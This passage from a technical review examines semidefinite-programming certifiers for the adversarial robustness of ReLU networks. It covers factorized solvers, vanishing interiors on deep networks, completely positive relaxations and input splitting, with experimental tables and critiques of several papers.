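Step 3 supplies the optimality certificate. For every matrix P that the SDP allows, the margin is at least z₀ + ⟨S, P⟩, where z₀ is a constant determined by the multipliers. At the solver's point, SU = 0, so the margin is exactly z₀. If S has no negative eigenvalue, ⟨S, P⟩ cannot be negative for any positive semidefinite P, so no allowed matrix has a margin below z₀. If S does have a negative eigenvalue −γ, moving a distance t in the new direction lowers the margin by t²γ, so step 4 gets the solver out of the local minimum.

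When the eigenvalue is slightly negative, the certifier subtracts the eigenvalue's absolute value times R², where R² is an upper limit on 1 plus the sum of all the squared neuron values. This keeps the bound valid, as in the first-order method.

The theory behind the algorithm requires that, at the solver's point, every neuron's incoming value is non-zero, and so is the part of its incoming vector perpendicular to e. The multipliers then exist and are unique. Chiu and Zhang compare this condition to the assumption, when training a ReLU network by gradient descent, that the search does not get stuck at the corner of the ReLU.

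A rank-one solution has no perpendicular parts, so the theorem does not cover the case where the relaxation is exact. The eigenvalue check can still succeed in that case, but the solver is not guaranteed to return the right multipliers. A full guarantee also requires r to grow like the square root of the number of neurons. Chiu and Zhang report that, in practice, r ≤ 10 reduced the gap between the primal and dual values to about 10⁻⁸, which leaves almost no solver error.

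### What the factorized solver certified

Chiu and Zhang tested three of Salman and colleagues' MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. One version of their certifier has no bounds on the hidden neurons, and the other uses the best bounds that linear programs can provide. The table gives the number of images certified, out of the first 1,000 that each network classifies correctly, followed by the seconds per image. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds.

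| Training | Region | Survived PGD | SDP with bounds | SDP without bounds | α,β-CROWN | Best linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD examples | Ball, 1.0 | 774 | 762 / 47 | 757 / 28 | 672 / 24 | 209 / 8 |
| On PGD examples | Ball, 1.5 | 471 | 411 / 56 | 392 / 20 | 248 / 138 | 11 / 11 |
| Ordinary training | Ball, 0.5 | 732 | 696 / 127 | 534 / 27 | 424 / 159 | 232 / 16 |
| On PGD examples | Box, 0.1 | 831 | 791 / 87 | 760 / 124 | 791 / 2 | 314 / 16 |
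| On PGD examples | Box, 0.15 | 626 | 484 / 127 | 366 / 125 | 535 / 22 | 11 / 15 |
| Ordinary training | Box, 0.03 | 775 | 729 / 143 | 617 / 107 | 713 / 16 | 278 / 4 |

For Euclidean balls, the SDP is clearly the best method, leaving 12 images undecided on the PGD-trained network at radius 1.0. The bound-propagation method *SDP-CROWN* (2025) later aimed at similar tightness with less computation. The box results, in Chiu and Zhang's appendix, are more mixed. On the PGD-trained network, α,β-CROWN ties with the SDP at ε = 0.1 and beats it by 51 images at 0.15, in a fraction of the time.

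The solver error is so small that when the SDP fails to certify an image and PGD fails to find an adversarial example, the cause must be the relaxation gap or a weak attack. A later certifier therefore keeps the factorization and tightens the relaxation by requiring products of neuron values to be non-negative.

Chiu and Zhang also compared average bounds on PGD-trained networks with 4, 6 and 9 hidden layers of 100 neurons. Without bounds on the hidden neurons, the SDP became loose at 6 layers, and for Euclidean balls at 9 layers it was looser than the best linear method. With bounds on the hidden neurons, it was much tighter than the linear method at every depth.

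### When a deep network leaves the solver no room

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, by Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, reports a different kind of solver failure on deep networks. An SDP is strictly feasible if at least one matrix that satisfies its constraints has only positive eigenvalues. Such matrices form the problem's interior. An interior-point solver moves through this interior until its primal and dual values agree, so it can fail if the interior is empty.

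A small example is the matrix with rows (1, z) and (z, Z), where z is a neuron's output and Z stands for its square. If the pre-activation bounds show that the neuron is always off, the SDP contains the constraint Z ≤ 0. Positive semidefiniteness requires Z ≥ z², so z and Z must both be zero. The only allowed matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so the problem has no interior.

Suppose the solver now tries to prove that z is at most zero, using a multiplier λ on the constraint Z ≤ 0. The best it can do is

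z ≤ z − λZ ≤ z − λz² ≤ 1/(4λ).

Increasing the multiplier λ brings this bound as close to zero as we like, but no finite λ makes it exactly zero. A bound of one millionth requires λ = 250,000. Losing the interior therefore leaves the bounds valid, but it can make the multipliers grow towards infinity, where rounding errors dominate.

The interior can also be too thin to help much. If the neuron's output can reach at most 0.01, the constraint becomes Z ≤ 0.01z. Some allowed matrices then have two positive eigenvalues, but the smaller one never exceeds 0.000025.

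Ueda and colleagues measured this thickness on networks with 20 neurons per layer and images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. For each problem, they used a solver with 512-bit arithmetic to search for the allowed matrix whose smallest eigenvalue was as large as possible. On MNIST, that eigenvalue averaged 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two hidden layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers, the solver finished only 18% of the problems, and the average was −4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

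A very thin interior would give the same numbers at ten layers, where they conclude that the interior is gone. Every real input supplies an allowed matrix, so the true value cannot be negative and the minus sign is solver error. From four layers to eight, the value falls about twentyfold for every two layers added. Continuing that trend gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ten layers, which is smaller than the solver error.

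Adding layers does not by itself remove the interior, either. The average of the matrices for many actual inputs is an allowed matrix, and it has only positive eigenvalues unless some weighted sum of the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs is zero over the whole region. A neuron that is always off creates such a sum, but extra layers do not necessarily create one.

Ueda and colleagues partly attribute the problem to always-off neurons that their preprocessing misses. This explanation has a flaw, because if the preprocessing misses a neuron, it has computed a positive upper bound for that neuron, and the constraint no longer forces Z to be zero.

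They also checked four networks from earlier research, using one problem for each, and report that the interior vanishes in all of them. But two of the two-layer networks gave positive values of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the average on their own two-layer networks. A nine-layer network gave −1.8 × 10⁻⁴, an error larger in magnitude than either positive value. These four results are too imprecise to support the claim.

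### Five attempts to restore the interior

The practical failures are real, whatever the exact cause. Ueda and colleagues ran an ordinary double-precision solver on full-size MNIST images, again with 20 neurons per layer, and tried five changes to the 2018 SDP:

- **Tolerance:** let each ReLU equation be off by up to 0.01.
- **Leaky ReLU:** let a neuron's output fall slightly below zero when its incoming value is negative.
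- **No hidden bounds:** keep the limits on the input pixels, but drop the upper and lower limits on every hidden neuron.
- **Matrix scaling:** rescale the rows and columns of the matrix by the neurons' upper limits.
- **Weight scaling:** rescale each layer's weights so that no neuron has very small ones.

The table shows the percentage of problems on which the solver failed to bring the primal and dual values within 10⁻⁶ of each other.

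| Hidden layers | 2018 SDP | LayerSDP | Tolerance | Leaky ReLU | No hidden bounds | Matrix scaling | Weight scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 86 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 34 | 100 | 100 |

The 2018 SDP failed on 41% of the problems, and dropping the hidden bounds solved 88% of those. Changing the tolerance also helped, but it loosened the bound considerably. The other three changes, including weight scaling, hardly helped at ten layers or more. Weight scaling came from a theorem in the paper, which limits the smallest eigenvalue when some neuron has small incoming weights. Its failure suggests that small weights are not the main cause of the solver's failures.

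An image can still be certified when the solver fails in this table, because the multipliers at the point where it stops may already prove a positive margin, as λ = 6 did in the two-neuron example. Ueda and colleagues did not count certificates. They also left out first-order methods, which they expect a missing interior to harm even more. That prediction is untested, because Dathathri and colleagues' largest test networks had only three hidden layers.

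### Should each neuron have its own bounds?

Ueda and colleagues argue that the usual bounds on each hidden ReLU harm the SDP without any benefit. They say that earlier researchers inherited these bounds from linear programming, which needs them to define the triangle relaxation, while an SDP can represent the ReLU without them. They report that dropping the bounds made deep problems solvable and reduced tightness only slightly.

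Researchers usually include the limits to keep the matrix entry for a square close to the square itself. The 2018 certifier was useless without them. Chiu and Zhang's comparison is better evidence of the limits' effect, because their solver error is close to zero and the two versions differ only in the limits. For the ordinarily trained network and a ball of radius 0.5, adding the limits raised the number of certified images from 534 to 696.

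Ueda and colleagues averaged the loss only over problems that every method solved. LayerSDP solved 2% of the ten-layer problems and none of the deeper ones, so their evidence on tightness comes almost entirely from shallower networks. We can learn little from it about deep networks, where Chiu and Zhang found that an SDP without the limits can do worse than a linear program.

The limits do not explain the thinning with depth either. When Ueda and colleagues repeated their eigenvalue measurement with limits only on the inputs, the values were roughly two to four times larger than the MNIST values with all the limits, but they still fell more than tenfold for every two layers added. The much higher success rate may be due as much to having fewer constraints as to the larger interior.

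Both findings can be true, since the limits reduce the relaxation gap but make the problem harder for an interior-point solver. On networks with up to nine hidden layers, the evidence favours keeping the limits and using a solver that can handle the harder problem, as Chiu and Zhang did. Neither team compared certified accuracy with and without the limits on deeper networks, so it is unclear whether to keep them there.

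## Requiring products of neuron values to be non-negative

Chiu and Zhang's solver left almost no solver error, so certifying more images with it requires a tighter relaxation. One way to tighten it is to require many more products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative, including the one that the SDP gets wrong in the two-neuron example. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in full to turn the margin problem into a convex program with no relaxation gap, then compares earlier SDP certifiers with that program.

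### A network written in non-negative numbers

Any number x is the difference between its positive part, x⁺ = max(x, 0), and its negative part, x⁻ = max(−x, 0). If x is the value entering a neuron, x⁺ is the ReLU's output. The neuron therefore satisfies

x⁺ ≥ 0, x⁻ ≥ 0, x⁺x⁻ = 0,

and the weights and bias determine the difference x⁺ − x⁻. Brown and colleagues split the inputs in the same way. They also turn each input limit, such as x ≤ u, into an equation x + s = u with a slack variable s ≥ 0. Every variable is now non-negative, and apart from x⁺x⁻ = 0 all the conditions that link them are linear equations.

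The lifted matrix P has a row for the number 1, two rows for each input, neuron and output, and one for each slack variable. For a network with 2 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 1 output, P has 31 rows, while the matrix in the 2018 SDP has 13.

Each linear equation goes into the program twice. If L is a weighted sum of the variables that must equal b, the matrix has to satisfy both

P[L] = b and P[L²] = b².

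In the vector picture, the linear half means that the projection of L's vector onto the unit vector e is b, and the squared half means that L's vector has length |b|. Only b·e has both properties. With only one half, the vector could have a component perpendicular to e.

### Three families of matrices

The remaining choice is which matrices P to allow. Three families matter here, and each contains the next:

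- **Positive semidefinite:** P = BBᵀ for some matrix B, whose rows can be any vectors.
- **Doubly non-negative:** P is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries, so no two of the vectors are more than 90 degrees apart.
- **Completely positive:** P = BBᵀ for some B that has no negative entries itself.

The last two families are the same for matrices with up to four rows, as So and Xu (2013) note in their review of earlier results in *When does cp-rank equal rank?*. They differ for matrices with five rows. For example, five unit vectors can be arranged in a ring so that each has a dot product of 0.6 with its two neighbours and 0 with the other two. The matrix of these dot products is doubly non-negative, and its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.03.

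But it is not completely positive. If the vectors had only non-negative coordinates, two vectors with a dot product of 0 could not both be positive in the same coordinate. Each coordinate could then be positive for at most two vectors, which would have to be neighbours. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so the five dot products between neighbours could add up to at most 2.5, half the vectors' total squared length. But they add up to 3. This inequality is a special case of one that So and Xu prove for rings of four or more vectors.

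### Why the completely positive program is exact

Brown and colleagues use a general theorem about quadratic programs to prove that if P must be completely positive, the program's minimum is the true smallest margin.

A completely positive matrix is a sum of terms vₖvₖᵀ in which no vₖ has a negative entry. Let ξₖ be the entry of vₖ in the row for the number 1. The squares of the ξₖ add up to 1, so they can serve as weights in an average. Dividing vₖ by ξₖ gives a candidate list of values for the whole network. (If ξₖ is zero, the term must be zero, because the input region is bounded.) The paired equations ensure that every candidate list fits the network's weights and biases and stays within the input limits.

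The ReLU condition then holds for every candidate too. The entry of P for x⁺x⁻ is a sum of one product per term. None of these products is negative, so if the sum is zero, each product is zero. Every candidate is therefore a real run of the network on an allowed input, and P is a weighted average of these runs. The margin in P is the weighted average of their margins, so it can't be lower than the smallest one.

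In an ordinary SDP, the vectors vₖ may have negative entries, so one term can contribute +1 to the entry for x⁺x⁻ while another contributes −1. The total is zero, as the constraint requires, but neither term describes a ReLU.

The exact program is still hard to solve, because even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The objective and the other constraints are linear, so all of the difficulty comes from requiring the matrix to be completely positive. Brown and colleagues therefore replace "completely positive" with "doubly non-negative", which gives an ordinary SDP. This is the first in a series of relaxations that approach the exact program, but the later ones need much larger SDPs.

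The argument also shows that a solution can be exact without having rank one. For a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1, Brown and colleagues solved the doubly non-negative relaxation and split the solution into four non-negative terms. Each term matched a different corner of the input box, and all four corners are worst cases. Under Zhang's 2020 definition of tightness, which requires a unique rank-one solution, this relaxation would be loose even though its bound is exact.

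### What the non-negative entries add

In the paired form, the slack variable for x ≤ u has the vector of u − x, and the one for x ≥ l has the vector of x − l. Their product is an entry of P. Requiring it to be non-negative gives

P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu,

which is the input constraint of the 2018 SDP. Brown and colleagues prove this in general. If two inequalities are in the program in paired form, their product is already there as well. Adding the limits on each neuron in this form would therefore supply all the products of limits that Lan and colleagues had to choose from.

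The triangle comes free too, at least in the first hidden layer. Take a neuron with incoming value x between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and let

T = u(x − l) − (u − l)x⁺.

The upper edge of the triangle is the condition T ≥ 0. Since x⁺x⁻ = 0, multiplying out gives

−ul·T = T² + l²·x⁺(u − x) + u²·x⁻(x − l).

In the relaxation, T² is the squared length of a vector, so it can't be negative. The other two terms are products of non-negative quantities. In the first layer, interval arithmetic computes u and l by adding up the input limits, so u − x and x − l are both sums of input slacks with positive weights. The relaxation therefore already requires both products to be non-negative, and since −ul is positive, T must be at least zero.

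For one hidden layer, the doubly non-negative relaxation is therefore at least as tight as the SDP with Batten and colleagues' triangle cut, even though the relaxation uses no separately computed pre-activation bounds. The argument doesn't carry over to deeper layers, because the program has no slack variables for the upper limits of hidden neurons.

The relaxation still has a gap, even for the two-neuron example. The true maximum is 2a and the 2018 SDP gives 2.41a, while a matrix that satisfies all the doubly non-negative constraints reaches about 2.08a. In this matrix, each neuron's input is about 0.95a and its output is about 1.04a.

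### Which constraints the earlier certifiers leave out

According to Brown and colleagues, the 2018 SDP lacks the squared half of the network equations and most of the non-negativity conditions on products. They find that DeepSDP lacks the squared network equations and the paired input constraints, and that it requires only the products of one neuron's positive part with another's negative part to be non-negative. DeepSDP does not require this of the product of two negative parts, which is negative in the two-neuron example.

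The first omission is real, but the second seems to come from how Brown and colleagues rewrote the older programs. In the original 2018 SDP, a neuron's incoming value has no row of its own, so its vector is automatically the weighted sum of the previous layer's vectors. In the rewritten version, the negative part has its own row, and only the linear half of the equation links it to the previous layer.

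This makes a large difference in the two-neuron example. In the rewritten version, the vector of the negative part can be as long as necessary, so each neuron's output can come as close as we like to its upper limit of 2a, whatever the inputs are. The bound becomes 4a, the sum of the two neurons' limits, which is worse than the triangle relaxation's 3a. The two versions of the 2018 SDP are therefore not equivalent as printed, although the paper presents them as such.

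For each pair of neurons, DeepSDP requires the sum of two products to be non-negative. In their rewriting of DeepSDP, Brown and colleagues require each product to be non-negative. The two forms are equivalent for actual neuron values, but the separate conditions are stricter in a relaxation.

### Removing one constraint at a time

To measure how much each constraint matters, Brown and colleagues generated 100 random networks with 2 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 1 output. They drew the weights and biases uniformly from −1 to 1, let both inputs range from −1 to 0.1, and computed the true minimum output with a mixed-integer solver. They then removed one kind of constraint at a time from the doubly non-negative relaxation. The table gives the relative error, which is the distance between the bound and the true minimum, divided by the true minimum.

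| Constraint removed | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Input limits, linear half | Smallest of all, sometimes zero |
| Input limits, squared half | Typically around 100 |
| Network equations, linear half | Typically around 100 |
| Network equations, squared half | 63 to 40,000 |
| Non-negativity of all products | 243 to 51,000 |

The linear half of the input limits matters least because the squared half already implies most of it. The squared half of the equation x + s = u fixes the length of the vector for x + s at u (here 0.1). A vector's projection is never longer than the vector, so x + s can be at most u. Since the slack s is non-negative, x ≤ u holds even without the linear half.

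Non-negativity matters so much because nothing else in this formulation limits the squares of the inputs. Without it, an input's vector can be arbitrarily long while its value stays in the allowed range. A neuron that receives this input can then have an arbitrarily large output. If any hidden neuron has a negative outgoing weight, the relaxation's minimum is minus infinity. With ten random weights, at least one is negative in all but about one network in a thousand. Removing the squared half of the network equations has the same effect, since it removes the constraint linking a neuron's vector to its inputs. The finite errors in the last two rows presumably show where the solver stopped.

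So the test confirms that the formulation needs these constraints, but it doesn't measure how much they would tighten a certifier that limits the squares in another way. Brown and colleagues' second test is more useful for that. It compared the full doubly non-negative relaxation with three earlier relaxations on the same networks. The full relaxation was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than the others'. The relaxations of Batten and colleagues and of Fazlyab and colleagues were sometimes exact, while the 2018 SDP never was. All three earlier relaxations did far better than the relaxations with a constraint removed. If the second test used the rewritten programs, it made the 2018 SDP look worse than it is.

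### A solution with two columns

Solving the relaxation directly takes a lot of computation. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons would need a matrix with more than 4,000 rows and about 8.6 million non-negativity conditions. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the Burer–Monteiro factorization that Chiu and Zhang had used for the 2018 SDP. It replaces the matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and requires every entry of YYᵀ to be non-negative. A general non-linear solver then looks for the lowest margin, starting from the neuron values at the centre of the input region.

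The search can stop at a local minimum, so with two columns the result can't be used as a bound until someone proves it optimal. So and Xu give a short proof that every doubly non-negative matrix of rank two is completely positive. If no two vectors in a plane are more than 90 degrees apart, they all fit within a quarter of the plane, so a rotation can make all their coordinates non-negative.

By the exactness argument, every two-column solution is then an average of at most two real runs of the network, so its margin, like that of a PGD attack, can never be below the true minimum. If the search stops at a margin of 0.3 while the true minimum is −0.1, reporting 0.3 as a lower bound would certify an unsafe input. The solution therefore needs an optimality certificate before its margin can be used as a lower bound.

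### Why the usual optimality check fails

Chiu and Zhang test whether the matrix S, built from the solver's multipliers, has a negative eigenvalue. Finding one is conclusive because their assumptions make the multipliers unique.

With the non-negativity conditions, the multipliers are no longer unique. Each condition has its own multiplier γ ≥ 0, which we subtract from the matching entry of S, and γ must be zero if the product is positive. Suppose two neurons' negative parts and their rows in Y are all zero at the solution. The product is then zero, and changing either row slightly leaves it at zero to first order. The usual first-order conditions therefore hold for every γ ≥ 0, and the solver may return any of these values.

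But the choice matters for the eigenvalues. Suppose the part of S for these two rows is

(1, 3)
(3, 1)

when γ = 0. Its smallest eigenvalue is −2, so the check fails. With γ = 3, the off-diagonal entries become zero and both eigenvalues are 1. The solution is the same in both cases, and γ = 3 may be enough to prove that it is optimal.

This happens in every network because at least one value in each pair of positive and negative parts is zero. For the 31-row matrix, a rank-one solution therefore has at least 13 zero values and 325 zero products, while Y has only 62 entries.

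Zhang and colleagues therefore search through all the allowed multipliers for the set that makes the smallest eigenvalue of S as large as possible:

maximize θ subject to S − θI ⪰ 0,

where I is the identity matrix and the multipliers must satisfy the first-order conditions. If the search reaches θ ≥ 0, the solution is optimal for the relaxation. There is no need to find the largest θ, since any non-negative value is enough. In practice, the solver's point satisfies the first-order conditions only approximately, so Zhang and colleagues allow small violations. The proof of optimality then holds only up to those tolerances.

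A negative answer is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues argue that it proves the solution is not optimal if the relaxation meets a suitable condition, such as strict feasibility. But this relaxation is never strictly feasible, because the two halves of a paired equation force the vector for L − b to be zero, which gives every allowed matrix a zero eigenvalue. Ueda and colleagues studied this missing interior, which the constraints here cause at every depth. An optimal solution could therefore lack a certificate unless the certifier first removes the redundant rows or another suitable condition holds.

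### The 2026 tests

Zhang and colleagues first repeated Brown and colleagues' setting of 100 random networks with 2 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 1 output. The two-column method found the exact minimum in 95% of the queries, and the eigenvalue search certified those solutions. They then tested 100 random networks per configuration, varying either the width of a single hidden layer or the number of four-neuron hidden layers. The method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of the queries, depending on the configuration. In 0.075% of the queries, it matched the exact minimum, but the search for a certificate ran out of time.

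The ordinary SDP's bounds moved further from the exact minimum as the networks became wider or deeper. This agrees with the earlier evidence on depth, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe their ordinary SDP as a relaxation of the problem with split neurons. If they left out the squared half of the network equations, part of the growing gap comes from rewriting the problem this way.

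The box plots also show the two-column method staying tight at every size, but this follows from leaving out every solution without a certificate. A certified solution has the relaxation's optimal margin, which can't be above the true minimum. That margin is also an average over real runs of the network, so it can't be below the true minimum either. It must therefore be exact, up to numerical tolerance, however loose the relaxation is on other networks.

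The better evidence for the relaxation is that it was exact in all but two of the instances Zhang and colleagues tested. In those two cases, and in the two-neuron example, Y would need at least three columns to reach the relaxation's optimum. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding columns when the check fails, as Chiu and Zhang do, but they have not yet developed the procedure or its theory for this relaxation.

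These networks all are tiny and have random weights. Ten neurons with two inputs divide the input plane into at most 56 regions, and the network is linear in each, so an exact method needs at most 56 small linear programs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the relaxation stays this tight on trained networks with hundreds of inputs.

### The cost of a certificate

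Zhang and colleagues also compared the running time of the two-column method with that of an interior-point solver on the full relaxation. The networks had k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs, with every weight set to 1 and every bias to 0. The two-column method was slower on small networks, but its running time grew much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the network's size. At k = 11 (143 inputs, neurons and outputs in total), the interior-point solver ran out of memory.

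The input region in this test was a single point, so running the network once gives the answer. If the solver started from the neuron values at the centre of the region, as it did in the other tests, it started at the solution. The test therefore shows how the computation needed to handle the constraints grows, but not how long a search over a region with more than one point would take.

The timing also excludes the eigenvalue search that produces the certificate. That search is an SDP with a matrix as large as the one the factorization was meant to avoid, and Zhang and colleagues solve it with an interior-point method. They say they chose this method for validation and leave a faster search to future work. Until a faster search exists, the fast part of the method produces only an unproved margin, and proving it takes about as much computation as solving the full relaxation.

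## Dividing the problem into cases to close the gap

The doubly non-negative relaxation needs a much larger matrix than the 2018 SDP. A certifier can instead divide the problem into parts on which the 2018 SDP has a smaller gap, and solve that SDP on each part. If the margin is positive on every part, the input is safe.

Smaller parts help because they limit how wrong the squares in the matrix can be. The 2018 SDP already uses the limits on each input to cap the excess of its square. The same cap works for any weighted sum t of inputs and neuron outputs that lies between l and u:

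P[t²] − P[t]² ≤ (P[t] − l)(u − P[t]).

In other words, the entry for t² must not rise above the chord (or secant) joining the points on the parabola t² at l and u. The right-hand side is at most (u − l)²/4, so halving the range cuts the largest possible excess over t² to a quarter. The certifiers in this section differ in which sum they choose for t and in what they do with the resulting cases.

### Splitting the input region

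In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) take t to be a single input. They cut the input box in two, solve an SDP on each half and keep the worse of the two bounds. They prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, the resulting bound is never looser than the bound for the whole box. The 2025 journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, presents the method as a form of branch-and-bound.

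In the two-neuron example, both inputs range from −a to a, the true maximum is 2a and the SDP's bound is 2.41a. Splitting the range of x₂ at zero lowers the bound to about 2.19a. The original SDP solution had x₂ = 0 with a² for its square, but on either half the chord now forces the square to be 0 when x₂ is 0. Splitting the range of x₁ instead leaves the bound at 2.41a, because the original solution has x₁ = a with the correct square, a², and so is still allowed on the half from 0 to a.

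The choice of which input to split therefore matters a great deal. Anderson and colleagues first show that splitting an input's range into equal parts minimizes an upper bound on the inputs' total excess. That bound is a quarter of the sum of the squared ranges. They then bound the relaxation error for one hidden layer, assuming that the relaxation and the real network have nearly the same worst-case input. This error bound is proportional to the largest absolute value that any input can reach, so they split the input that can reach it.

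This rule is weak because one of the two halves still contains the extreme value, so the error limit for the worse half does not improve. The rule also does not account for how the weights combine the inputs. In the two-neuron example, it gives x₁ and x₂ the same score, although only x₂ is worth splitting.

The first test varied the number of inputs to networks with 100 hidden neurons and five outputs. Each row of the table comes from one network with normally distributed random weights and one input box with ε = 0.5. The bounds are upper bounds, so lower is better.

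| Inputs | SDP, whole box | SDP, two halves | Reduction, SDP | Reduction, linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.82 | 14.83 | 11.85% | 7.10% |
| 10 | 33.62 | 32.96 | 1.98% | 6.07% |
| 20 | 54.02 | 54.01 | 0.02% | 5.68% |
| 40 | 104.90 | 104.38 | 0.49% | 1.16% |
| 80 | 310.37 | 310.31 | 0.02% | 5.98% |
| 100 | 383.63 | 383.50 | 0.03% | 0.42% |

The limit on the total excess suggests why the benefit disappears. Halving one input's range removes three quarters of that input's share, which is 15% of the total with five equal ranges but only 0.75% with 100. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

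For the linear relaxation, Anderson and colleagues cut the region along the boundary where a first-layer neuron switches on. The neuron is linear on each side of the cut, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. At an incoming value of 0, the triangle allows an output as high as u|l|/(u − l), while the real output is 0. They choose the neuron with the largest product of this height and its weight in the objective. With one hidden layer, cutting along every neuron's boundary makes the linear relaxation exact, but n neurons can require 2ⁿ linear programs. Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the best few neurons to cut along is NP-hard.

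They tested twelve networks, including six with uniformly distributed weights, and say that splitting improves the linear bound by a fairly constant 5 to 10% as the input grows. But the improvement was below 5% on five of the networks, and on one it was zero.

The second test varied the depth, using five inputs and ten neurons per hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Linear, whole region | Reduction, linear | SDP, whole box | SDP, two halves | Reduction, SDP |
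|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 30.79% | 4.70 | 4.65 | 1.12% |
| 2 | 46.29 | 3.03% | 2.42 | 1.94 | 19.94% |
| 3 | 626.96 | 0.00% | 36.29 | 34.36 | 5.31% |
| 4 | 5,229.32 | 0.00% | 179.79 | 167.34 | 6.93% |

Anderson and colleagues tested networks with up to six hidden layers and report that the SDP's improvement from splitting stayed around 10%, while the linear relaxation's fell to almost nothing from three layers on. They explain that splitting the linear relaxation makes one early neuron exact, but errors from the triangle relaxations in later layers still compound. The SDP links the layers, so a tighter limit on an input also restricts the neurons that depend on it.

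The 10% improvement is a share of the bound, not of the relaxation gap, so it does not show how much of the looseness splitting removed. It also comes from a single random network for each depth. A split roughly doubles the solving time, from 0.99 to 1.88 seconds at four layers. At the same depth, replacing the linear relaxation with the unsplit SDP adds only 0.34 seconds and lowers the bound from 5,229 to 180, a far larger improvement than splitting gives.

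Splitting was most useful where the linear relaxation narrowly failed. On a one-layer classifier for Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, splitting let the linear relaxation certify all ten test inputs, up from none. The SDP was tighter still, and splitting did not noticeably improve it.

### Cutting where the solution is wrong

With many inputs, it makes more sense to look for the sum whose square is most wrong. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) finds this sum from the SDP's solution. For each pair of values, the method subtracts the product of their single entries from the matrix entry for their product. These differences form a positive semidefinite matrix, which is zero if the solution comes from a real input. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue gives the weights of a sum t whose square is badly wrong. In the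 two-neuron example, the only such sum, up to scale, is t = x₂ + (z₁ − z₂)/2. The solution gives 0 for t but 2.25a² for its square.

One iteration of their algorithm has five steps:

1. Take the current SDP solution and find every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds a threshold γ.
2. For each eigenvector, solve two more SDPs to find the smallest and largest possible values of t.
3. Divide this range into equal intervals, using Q dividing points, and draw a chord across the parabola in each interval.
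4. Solve a linear program that searches for a single linear inequality that holds in every interval but excludes the current solution. If there is one, keep it as a cut.
5. Solve the original SDP again with all the cuts found so far.

A real input always falls in one of the intervals, so the cut never excludes it. Step 4 merges the cases into one convex problem, so the algorithm does not have to solve a separate SDP for each interval.

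The bound cannot get worse from one iteration to the next. Ma and Sojoudi also claim that it reaches the true value after infinitely many iterations if γ = 0 and Q tends to infinity. The proof seems to have two gaps. It shows that the bound falls whenever the algorithm finds a cut, but a falling bound can still level off above the true value. And the linear program in step 4 cannot express positive semidefiniteness, so it may find no cut when one is needed.

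This happens in the two-neuron example. The SDP's solution is the average of two made-up points, both with x₁ = a and the same product entries as that solution. In one, x₂ = 0.75a and the outputs are 1.96a and 0.46a; in the other, x₂ = −0.75a and the outputs are swapped. Both points satisfy all the linear constraints, and only positive semidefiniteness rules them out. They give t the values 1.5a and −1.5a, for which 2.25a² is the correct square. Any linear inequality that holds at both points also holds at their average, so the algorithm finds no cut however finely it divides the range, and the bound stays at 2.41a.

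The method did much better in the experiments, which used Iris classifiers and at most ten iterations. The last three columns give the percentage of inputs certified.

| Hidden layers | ε | Dividing points | Plain SDP | Secant cuts | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.075 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.075 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

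The gain from nothing to 80% or more is large, but the sample is tiny. Ma and Sojoudi plot five inputs per network, and every percentage is a multiple of 20, so each input probably accounts for 20 points. They credit the finer division for the rise from 60% to 100% at 15 layers. But the plain SDP's total excess does not depend on the dividing points, and it still differs between those two rows (492 and 514), so the rows must use different networks or inputs.

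With ten hidden layers, each input took 143 to 166 seconds, which is slow for a network with four inputs. The linear program in step 4 used about 60% of that time.

### Why the findings on product cuts disagree

Ma and Sojoudi said that the cut-based techniques available at the time brought no meaningful improvement. Two years later, Lan and colleagues reported that their product cuts raised certified accuracy from 35% to 70% on an MNIST network with about 1,000 neurons.

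The papers study different networks, but the difference that matters is in their cuts. Ma and Sojoudi examined a single product, (z − s)² ≥ 0, where s is the value entering the neuron and z is its output. They prove that the SDP already implies this inequality, as it implies that any squared length is nonnegative. Lan and colleagues' cuts come from products that involve the limits on neuron values. Ma and Sojoudi left those limits out of their multiplication, and the SDP does not imply the resulting products. Ma and Sojoudi also kept only products of a neuron with itself, which discards (z₁ − s₁)(z₂ − s₂) ≥ 0, the cut that lowers the two-neuron bound to 2.31a.

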